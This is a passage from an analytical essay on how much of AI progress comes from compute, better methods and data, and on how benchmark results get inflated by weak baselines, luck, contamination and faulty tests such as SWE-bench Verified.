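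With the new loss, the network got every training digit right but slightly more test digits wrong, a sign of memorising. The later changes mostly made memorising harder. Shifting the images means the network rarely sees the same picture twice. Dropout sets a random quarter of the signals entering one layer to zero at each training step, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Karpathy found that max(0, z) did little by itself and credited the gain from the last step to dropout.

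Altogether, the new ideas cut errors by about 60% without making the finished network slower at reading a digit. But some of that gain required training the network for nearly four times as long, which would have taken almost 12 days in 1989.

More data also helped. With 50,000 training digits, the 1989 recipe reached 2.74% error and the modern recipe reached 1.25%. The share of the total improvement that came from technique depends on which change we make first. On a logarithmic scale, where successive percentage cuts add up, the modern techniques account for 80% of the improvement if they come first and 66% if the extra data come first. A common remedy is to average over both orders, which gives a Shapley value of 73%.

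These percentages are rough. Karpathy watched the test score as he chose his changes, and the difference between 1.59% and 1.25% is only eight misread digits. But the drop from 82 mistakes to 32 is too large to be luck.

The age of the techniques also matters for claim A. Dropout dates from 2012, and AdamW is later. But the random shifts produced about half of the gain from technique, and by 1998 LeCun's own group was enlarging its training set with artificially distorted digits. Researchers could therefore have achieved a good part of the improvement in the 1990s.

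Karpathy thought that little apart from size had changed in 33 years. Modern image networks have about a million times as many parameters, and many techniques invented since 1989 help only in networks far larger than the 1989 one. He tried a transformer of about the same size as the old convolutional network, and it performed worse. So we can't judge from this exercise how much the transformer contributes to a large language model.

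### Effective compute

For language models, researchers usually start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. It is roughly 6ND for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the compute, its efficiency gain is 2. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain, so ten times as much physical compute, used with methods three times as efficient, gives thirty times as much effective compute.

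The best-known estimate of the gain comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with their losses on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text, and fitted the formula

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β, with N_eff = N e^(gt) and D_eff = D e^(ht)

Here t is time in years, and g and h are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and tokens. Effective compute then grows at the rate g + h even if the hardware stays the same. The fit gave a doubling time for effective compute of 8.4 months, or growth of nearly threefold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the doubling time.

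Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, accounting for 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. In a Shapley analysis of pairs of models, scaling accounted for 60–95% of the improvement, including 81% between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3.

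Ho and colleagues acknowledged that nobody has observed a gain of 22,000 in a single comparison. The laboratories adopted better methods and bigger computers at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula also assumes that everyone in a given year uses equally good methods. Anson Ho has since conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this assumption may be a serious flaw. One critic calculated that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

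### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000 figure by experiment. They trained three kinds of small network, with up to 29 million parameters: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without four refinements made since 2017, and an LSTM like one a good researcher would have built before transformers. This is close to the test needed for claim A, because the LSTM got modern training data and the same kind of tuning as the others.

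Most of the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying them would make the modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure at a modest level of performance was 7.9. Even with generous allowances for better data, better tokenization and a design that uses only part of the network for each token, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

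The LSTM fell further behind as the standard rose. At a more demanding level of performance it needed 29 times as much compute as the transformer. To see why, suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as A·C^(−a) for the LSTM and as B·C^(−b) for the transformer, where C is compute and b is larger than a. The transformer matches an LSTM trained with compute C while using less by a factor of

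f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

This factor grows with C. For example, if a were three quarters of b, every 10,000-fold increase in compute would multiply the transformer's advantage by ten. The modern and retro transformers had nearly the same exponent, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

At the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, an early transformer's projected advantage over the LSTM is a factor of 352. Dividing the compute budget better between model size and training text multiplies that by 3.7. Researchers at OpenAI had advised in 2020 that larger budgets should go mostly into larger models, but DeepMind showed in 2022 that the amount of text should grow just as fast as the model. Everything else multiplies the gain by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The transformer and the better division of the budget, whose value depends on scale, account for 88% of that total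 when measured logarithmically.

If this is right, claim A fails its test, and by a wider margin the more compute the old network gets. But the figure of 352 is an extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and the projection extends to about 100,000 times that. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the result a great deal. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap, as Gundlach and colleagues admit.

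### Dividing the credit

Epoch AI, the research institute behind the 2024 estimate, published a higher one in December 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. Each family of Meta's Llama models includes several sizes trained with one recipe, so the paper used them to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone. An e-fold (about 2.7-fold) increase in compute raised the score by 0.168 on average. Scores at the frontier rose by 0.297 a year on top of what compute could explain. This is equivalent to the compute needed for a given score falling by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

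The estimate depends heavily on the choice of model family. Llama 2 gives a 4-fold saving per year and Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold saving, while the full range is 1 to 50. The calculation also assumes that better methods save the same proportion at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the proportion varies with scale.

Suppose physical training compute grows fivefold a year, slightly faster than the 4.1-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of s each year, physical compute accounts for ln 5 / ln(5s) of the growth in effective compute.

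| Yearly saving from better methods | Source | Share due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | Low end of the 2025 range | 100% |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024, rounded | 59% |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025, central estimate | 47% |
| 10× | Anson Ho's personal best guess, in a newsletter of Epoch AI | 41% |
| 50× | High end of the 2025 range | 29% |

Some estimates are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score. A commenter on the piece objected that developers tune later models more closely to the benchmarks and that more test questions leak into their training data, both of which would make the saving in compute look larger than it is.

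Even perfect data would not give a unique split between algorithms and computing power, because the split depends on the order of the changes, as it did in Karpathy's exercise. In round numbers, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is a factor of 8 at a small scale and 350 after a million-fold increase in compute. If researchers adopt the transformer first, it contributes a factor of 8, or 11% of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. If they buy the computers first, the transformer contributes a factor of 350, or 30%. The difference between the two, a factor of about 44, exists only because both changes happened, so any rule for assigning it to one of them is a convention.

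The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large transformers, all with the same design. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but the same models' advantage over a plain transformer stays at a constant factor of 2.

"Algorithmic" is also a doubtful label for the progress that more compute doesn't explain. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that most of it comes from better training text. A September 2026 experiment, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, supports this. It combined seven training recipes with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. With the largest budget, 10^19 FLOP, six years of better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

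The joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. That is not much more than the gain from the text alone, and well below the 44 times that multiplying the two savings would give. The models were also tiny by current standards, and careful selection of text probably matters most when a model has little room to store it. Better recipes may have helped chiefly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment this small cannot measure.

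All these figures cover the first stage of training, on text, and include later stages only partly or not at all. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models helped as much as a tenfold increase in first-stage compute. There is no comparable series for the reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since 2024, because the laboratories publish too little about what they spend on it.

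### The Bitter Lesson

A sceptic can attribute these results largely to spending. Roughly half of the growth in effective compute came from larger computers, and much of the rest came from the transformer, which helps mainly because the computers are larger. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly doubts that models have become much better at learning from few examples, and suspects that the laboratories have mostly made the training data broader and better. If he is right, the field has come only a little closer to general intelligence as ARC Prize defines it, however many new tasks the models can do.

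Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that reliance on computing power is a strength. He argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), based on 70 years of AI research, that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to work as if their computers will stay the same, so they build their own knowledge of the problem into their systems, which helps for a while. Then computing power becomes much cheaper, and a simpler method that can use it performs better.

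Sutton's first example is chess, where the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game instead, and Sutton recalls that they dismissed the winner as "brute force". He draws the same lesson from Go, speech recognition and computer vision. For Sutton, subtracting the contribution of hardware is the wrong way to judge ideas, because the best ideas are the ones that keep improving as hardware becomes more powerful.

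The transformer fits his description well. It was no help in a network the size of LeCun's, it beat the LSTM by a factor of 8 in small experiments, and it may be hundreds of times better at the scale of 2023. A researcher who had thought of it in 1989 would probably have discarded it. The LSTM is also a general method that can use more compute, but it improved more slowly in these experiments. Somebody had to find the design that makes better use of faster computers, and the sceptic gives that discovery too little credit.

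Sutton's argument doesn't refute claim D, though, because he doesn't claim that any particular method will scale all the way to general intelligence. He claims only that methods which scale will beat methods that depend on built-in knowledge. Chess search improved with every generation of computers but could still only play chess. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who did as much as anyone to scale up neural networks, no longer expects scale to be enough. He called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted a new age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

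## New methods compared with well-tuned old ones

Counting methods caught up with word2vec in 2015, and researchers have found the same pattern in language modelling, image retrieval, recommendation and search. A new method beats an old one when first published, but most of the gain disappears when somebody tunes the old one as carefully. These studies are the strongest evidence for claim B, that the gains come from tuning systems to the datasets used to score them.

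### Old methods that caught up

The fairest comparison is in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017), which retrained the LSTM, a design from 1997, alongside two rivals from 2016. People had designed one rival, the recurrent highway network, and an automatic search had picked the other from thousands of candidates. A program then searched for the best settings for all three, such as the learning rate and the amount of dropout, running about 1,500 trials for one of the networks.

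The table gives perplexities for networks with 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per word, so lower is better. A model that always gave equal probability to 58 words, one of them the correct next word, would have a perplexity of 58.

| Network | Penn Treebank, as published before | Penn Treebank, tuned again | Wikitext-2, tuned again |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
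| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Automatically designed network | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1.0 is too large to be noise, so even its narrow lead on Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, is probably real. The automatic search had chosen its design by the score on Penn Treebank, which may be why that design did worse on Wikitext-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles. On a third dataset, the LSTM and the highway network were practically tied.

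Like the 1989 digit reader, though, the winning LSTM was an old design, from 1997, that needed new techniques. It used a form of dropout from 2016 and shared one table of embeddings between reading words and predicting them, which was also a recent idea. Without the shared table, its perplexity on Penn Treebank rose to 63.2, and without that form of dropout it rose to 64.5. Either change would have put it behind both rivals.

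*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that older methods similarly caught up with newer ones in image retrieval. Metric learning trains a network to give similar embeddings to pictures of the same kind of thing, such as one species of bird, so that a program can find other photographs of it. The contrastive loss, which dates from 2006, penalises the network for placing two pictures of one species far apart or two pictures of different species too close together. Later papers often claimed more than double its accuracy.

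Musgrave and colleagues compared 14 training methods from 2006 to 2019 on the same network. For each method, they searched for good settings over 50 rounds using half of the classes in each dataset, then tested on the other half and averaged the results of ten training runs. On bird photographs, the nearest picture was of the right species 68.1% of the time with the contrastive loss and 67.7% with the best newer method. The best newer method did better on cars (85.5% to 81.8%) and on products from online shops (76.2% to 73.1%), but these gains over 13 years were far short of a doubling.

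Much of the apparent doubling came from a poor implementation of the old method, the contrastive loss. This 2016 implementation used only half as many pairs as there were pictures in a batch, so a batch of 32 pictures supplied 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Many later researchers copied the resulting low scores into their papers instead of running the contrastive loss themselves. Some also used a better network than their competitors. Before any training on birds, GoogleNet got 41.1% right and the newer ResNet50 got 48.7%, so a team that switched networks started more than seven points ahead.

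Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt had criticized this kind of misattribution in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). Researchers change several things at once, including the settings, and then credit the new idea in the title. Musgrave and colleagues cite a 2019 paper whose code froze certain parameters during training. According to a comment in the code, this added two points on the bird photographs, but the paper never mentioned it. They add that if a method's gain does not exist, the theory offered to explain it must also be wrong.

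### Recommendation and search

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, are a worse case. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 neural recommenders from papers at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They compared these with simple methods, mostly ones that recommend items similar to those a user has already chosen. The similarity between items i and j is

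s_ij = r_i·r_j / (|r_i| |r_j| + h)

where r_i records which users chose item i. This is the cosine from latent semantic analysis with one addition, the number h, which lowers the similarity of items that few people have chosen. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple method, and six of the seven neural recommenders often lost to at least one of them.

In one test, a program's first five suggestions had to include an item the user had chosen. A neural method succeeded 42% of the time, while a list of the most popular items, identical for every user, succeeded 54% of the time. Another neural method scored 50% higher than any simple one on film ratings, but only with the test data that its developers had shared, in which popular films were far too common. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the ratings at random, as its developers said they had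 done, the method found 18% of the relevant films in its first 20 suggestions. The popularity list also found about 18%, and the best simple method found 29%.

The seventh recommender beat the simple methods by 10–20%. A well-tuned linear model from 2011 performed nearly as well, and slightly better on some measures.

In this study, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the simple methods themselves but ran the neural ones with their published settings. This is probably a small problem, since the neural methods' developers had chosen those settings for the same datasets. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues also found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural recommenders.

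Search engines have the longest record, and it shows that the problem is older than deep learning. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) compared results from 1998 to 2008 on standard collections of documents and queries. Dozens of papers had claimed improvements, often statistically significant, but there was little sign of overall progress over the decade. A shorter version, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), covers 108 papers. On one popular collection, a free search program called Terrier beat all but four of the results published after its release in 2005. The survey found steady improvement on a different task involving web pages, so its method could detect progress.

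Jimmy Lin of the University of Waterloo thought little had changed by the time neural networks arrived. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), he described the field's culture as "leaderboard chasing". Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, then checked 109 papers that had used the same test collection, with 249 queries, in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019). The best score dated from 2009. In 60% of the papers, even the best result scored lower than a free program with its default settings.

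Armstrong and colleagues' title refers to a problem with experiments of this kind. One researcher might improve plain keyword search by adding related words to each query, and another might improve it with a neural network that recognises related words. Both methods may work, but they use the same clue, so combining them may be no better than using one. Yang and colleagues therefore added five neural models to a search program that already expanded its queries and had well-chosen settings. Without them, its average precision was 0.303. Only one model made a statistically significant difference, raising it to 0.315. The paper that introduced this model had reported twice as large a gain, over a much weaker baseline. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, report that a later study with more models and entirely different code got the same result.

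Sometimes the comparisons are too poor to tell whether a field has progressed. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, reviewed 81 papers on pruning, which means removing parameters from a trained network to make it smaller. A quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with only one. Together, the 81 papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network. Blalock and colleagues concluded that nobody could say how much progress there had been, which doesn't mean there had been none. Pruning clearly works, but an influential 2015 method, which removes the parameters closest to zero, had already appeared in 1989.

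### How luck raises a score

Even without any unfairness, trying many versions of a system produces scores that are too high. Suppose a laboratory builds 20 variants, each of which would get 80% right in the long run, and tests them on 1,000 questions. The standard error, a measure of how far a score typically strays from the true accuracy, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 1.26 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will score about 1.87 × 1.26 = 2.4 points too high if the variants' errors are independent. A paper that compares it with a single run of an equally good old method will report a gain of about 2.4 points from luck alone.

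Real variants tend to get the same questions wrong, which reduces the inflation. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation falls by half, to 1.2 points, but many published improvements are no larger than that.

The usual remedy is to choose the best variant using one set of questions, called a validation set, and then score it once on a separate test set. Most of the metric learning papers had no validation set. The researchers checked the test score repeatedly during training and reported the best one.

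A validation set does not correct for unequal tuning effort, though. If a team tries 20 settings for its own method and one for the old method, its system may really be better than the old one as the team ran it, but because of the settings rather than the new idea. Unlike a lucky score, a gain from good settings remains when somebody repeats the test. For example, the tuned LSTM of 2017 was a better language model than earlier LSTMs, even though its design was 20 years old.

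### Reasoning models and random rewards

Developers of reasoning models often use very small tests, which make luck much more important. The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model had an even chance of solving each problem, its scores would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The best of 20 runs would be about 17 points above the model's average. Averaging ten runs would reduce the standard deviation to 2.9 points.

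Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several recent training recipes under uniform conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Scores on mathematics tests changed with the random seed, the prompt format and even the hardware. Most of the gains from reinforcement learning were modest and far below the published claims, especially on small tests such as AIME. The gains from training on worked solutions held up better. The recipes were for small, openly available models, so the results are evidence about a wave of papers from early 2025 and not about the largest systems, whose training outsiders can't repeat.

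In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model tries many answers and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues replaced that check with other rules. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems.

| What training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 |
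|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 points |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 points |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can only have brought out something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen's habit of writing out its reasoning as computer code without running it. Answers containing such code were more often correct, and their share rose from 65% to over 90% during training. The training algorithm limits how much each step can change the model, and Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours whatever the model already does often. Without it, random rewards should on average push a model equally towards and away from any habit. Similar training did little for models from other families, such as Meta's Llama.

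Other researchers soon questioned the size of the effect. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu argued that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, had understated how well the models did before training. If so, these papers had repeated the older mistake of using a weak baseline, in this case the model before training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributed much of the effect to contamination, because Qwen's training data seemed to include many of the MATH-500 problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

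A higher score after reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned to reason better. A convincing experiment needs a properly measured starting score, more than one family of models and a comparison with random rewards. Correct rewards still helped, since they gave the largest gain on Qwen and were the only ones that worked reliably on new problems.

### How far the argument reaches

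These studies explain many differences of a few points between rival methods from the same period. Sceptics sometimes cite them as if they explained AI progress in general, but it is much harder to see how they could explain an improvement from almost no correct answers on a task to almost all.

Luck can't explain a jump from near zero to a high score. In the example with 1,000 questions, even a million independent variants would raise the best score by only about six points, from 80% to 86%. If the true accuracy were 1%, the best of a million variants would score about 3%. Better settings can raise scores by more than luck can, as the LSTM shows, but they worked there because the network could already predict text fairly well. A score near zero can also be misleading if the test software rejects correct answers because of their format, but for this to explain the jump, it would have to be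 shown to have happened to every earlier system.

Leaked answers, or training on close copies of the test questions, could in principle produce such a jump. But showing that this happened would require evidence other than a comparison of tuned and untuned methods.

The studies also leave out most of the progress by design. Musgrave and colleagues ran the 2006 recipe on a network from 2015 that had already learned from more than a million photographs. Their flat trend shows that the choice of recipe hardly mattered, but a researcher in 2006, without that network, could not have reached 68% on the bird dataset. Blalock and colleagues found that pruning a network generally helps less than switching to a better design. In 2017, Melis and colleagues found that the LSTM beat other networks that read step by step, on small datasets. They did not test it against the transformer, which needed far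 less compute in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

Search offers a direct test, because Lin, one of the sharpest critics of false progress against weak baselines, had a strong baseline ready and changed his mind when a new method beat it. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer that had learned from a large amount of text before anyone trained it to rank documents. An early system that used BERT, noted by Yang and colleagues, scored 0.538 on a measure of the first 20 results, compared with 0.451 for their well-tuned keyword search and 0.472 for the best of the five neural models they had added to that search. In *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), which he wrote a year after his original complaint but which went online later, Lin publicly recanted his "heretical beliefs". Lin and colleagues later called the combination of transformers and training on raw text a "paradigm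 shift".

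## Old benchmarks replaced by fresh test questions

Leaked answers and training on close copies of the test questions are harder to rule out than luck. The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model scores as well on them. If Claim B is right, the score will fall.

### Rebuilt image tests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt two of the most popular image recognition tests. In CIFAR-10, a program must sort small pictures into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. Researchers had tuned their programs on the same test images for almost ten years, so they had many chances to pick programs that happened to suit those images.

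Recht and colleagues followed the original methods as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from the collection that the old ones came from, and two of the researchers labelled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals. At least ten paid online workers looked at each photograph and judged whether it showed a given object. The researchers then chose 10,000 photographs that the workers had accepted about as often as the original images.

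Every program did worse on the new images.

| Test | Program | Old images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | An early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best program in the study | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, the 2012 network of Hinton and his students | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | Best program in the study | 82.9% | 72.2% |

If the programs had merely adapted to the old images, the later ones should have lost the most, because researchers had had more time to tune them. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and the later programs' lead grew. From AlexNet to the best program, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet images and by 28.2 points on the new ones. Across all the programs, a straight line described the relationship well:

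CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old test went with a gain of more than a point on the new one. The steep slope for CIFAR-10 is partly a ceiling effect, since programs that all score above 93% have little room to differ. But a ceiling can't explain why the programs' ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that their results don't rule out the possibility that tuning had raised every program's score by the same amount.

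They thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. When they chose only the photographs that workers had accepted most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test instead of 11.8 points lower. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later explained how harder images had got in. Votes from ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. An image that 60% of people would accept has a 12% chance of getting exactly eight votes out of ten, which makes it look like an 80% image. Flickr had more images with low acceptance rates than ImageNet, so more of its apparent 80% images were less recognisable than their votes suggested.

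Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image and found average acceptance rates of 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this difference, 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained. Ten years of tuning on the same images had therefore added at most a few points to ImageNet scores, unless something else masked the effect.

### New arithmetic problems for language models

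The image programs learned from a fixed set of pictures that did not include the test, but language models learn from much of the web, where anyone can post test questions and answers. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that this had raised scores on GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

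Zhang and colleagues paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8k, and kept the problems private. Other people who were shown four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder.

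| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat (01.AI) | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meta) | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 93.1% | 92.9% |

Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models lost accuracy at almost every size, and Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, at 8 points. The strongest models of the time lost nothing measurable. (Differences of two points could easily be chance with this many questions.)

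The developers of the strongest models may have cleaned their training data more carefully, or these models may have been good enough at arithmetic that a few memorized answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. A model whose score drops may still have some ability to reason. Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, about as many as a Meta model with more than 25 times as many parameters.

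### Three faults and their detectors

Contamination, repeated selection (keeping whichever of many versions scores best on one test) and training on near-copies can all inflate a score. Near-copies are questions that are worded differently from the test's but need the same solution, or that imitate the test's format.

Fresh questions can reveal contamination and repeated selection, but only if they are exactly as hard as the old ones, and the ImageNet case shows that this is difficult to achieve. They are much worse at revealing training on near-copies of the old questions, because that training also helps with fresh questions of the same type.

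Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, demonstrated this with Olmo 3, a language model whose training data are public. They trained the model on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Training on texts that covered similar topics but were not near-copies of the puzzles made hardly any difference. Accuracy on a related test of detective puzzles did not improve either, but this is weak evidence because Olmo was barely better than guessing on it.

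Near-copies of test questions are common in training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo's later-stage training data and 1% of its first-stage data. They found a near-copy of every task in MBPP, a test of short programming exercises, and of 76% of the problems they checked from the programming contest site Codeforces. Standard filters look for matching strings of text, and the best one removed only 6.5% of these near-copies. The researchers also mixed near-copies of MuSR puzzles into other training data at a rate of 4 items in 10,000, their estimate for real data. This raised scores on unseen MuSR puzzles by 10–11 points. They had found no near-copies of MuSR in Olmo's data, so the experiment shows how much near-copies can raise a score but doesn't measure their effect on Olmo's scores.

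Verbatim completion checks only for contamination. A researcher gives a model part of a test and sees whether it writes out the rest. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applied a strict form of this check to four publicly available models that had been through only the first stage of training. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers. One of these reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original. The table covers HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and GSM8k, followed by the average over 20 benchmarks.

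| Model | HumanEval recited | GSM8k recited | Average score | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Baidu's model drops from first place to last. The correction is harsh. It lowers the model's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, though a current model could surely solve more of these tasks without having seen them. The 16.6 points are therefore an upper limit on what the recited questions added. But the method misses paraphrased questions and any that a model has learned from but cannot recite, so a model that recites nothing may still be contaminated. Contamination may also add little to a score. The Llemma models' training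 data contained a few GSM8k problems, but Zhang and colleagues found hardly any drop on GSM1k.

### Tests that keep changing

Writing a fresh test by hand is expensive, and the test is no longer fresh once it is public. Some benchmarks therefore keep adding new questions and score each model on those that appeared after its training ended.

Score drops on fresh questions vary a good deal. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses recent medical cases, and 32 of the 38 models tested scored lower on cases from after their training than on the whole collection. The largest drop was only 3.99%. This comparison understates the difference because the whole collection includes the recent cases. But medical knowledge changes, so some of the drop comes from outdated knowledge rather than contamination.

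A much larger drop appears in *AlgoBench* (2026), where GPT-4o solved 82.4% of programming problems from 2020 but only 63.8% of those from 2024. The newer problems may have been harder, but the benchmark also includes altered versions of the same problems, on which GPT-4o's accuracy works out at 44.2% for 2020 and 40.7% for 2024. If difficulty accounts for that 3.5-point drop, familiarity with the older problems accounts for about 15 of the 18.6 points lost on the originals. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this is not evidence about the strongest current models.

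*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that a recent date doesn't guarantee that a question is new. For example, a teacher who writes an exam in 2026 may reuse a problem from 1990. Like other fresh questions, questions chosen by date also can't reveal whether a model was trained on near-copies of them.

### SWE-bench and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of programming ability from 2024 until early 2026, had both contamination and faulty marking. Each task gives the model a real bug report or request from one of 12 public Python projects, along with the code as it was before programmers fixed the problem. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests then check that the change works and that nothing else has broken. The original version, from 2023, had many defective tasks, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks and kept 500 for the Verified version.

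By February 2026, the best score had risen by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

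- In 49 tasks, the tests insist on details that the description leaves open. One set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution with another name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests check for extra features. One description covers a single bug, but the original programmer had fixed three at once, and the tests check all three.
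- The other seven had various faults.

These faults make models look less capable than they are. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%, so 80.9% was already close to the highest score we could expect from a model that didn't cheat.

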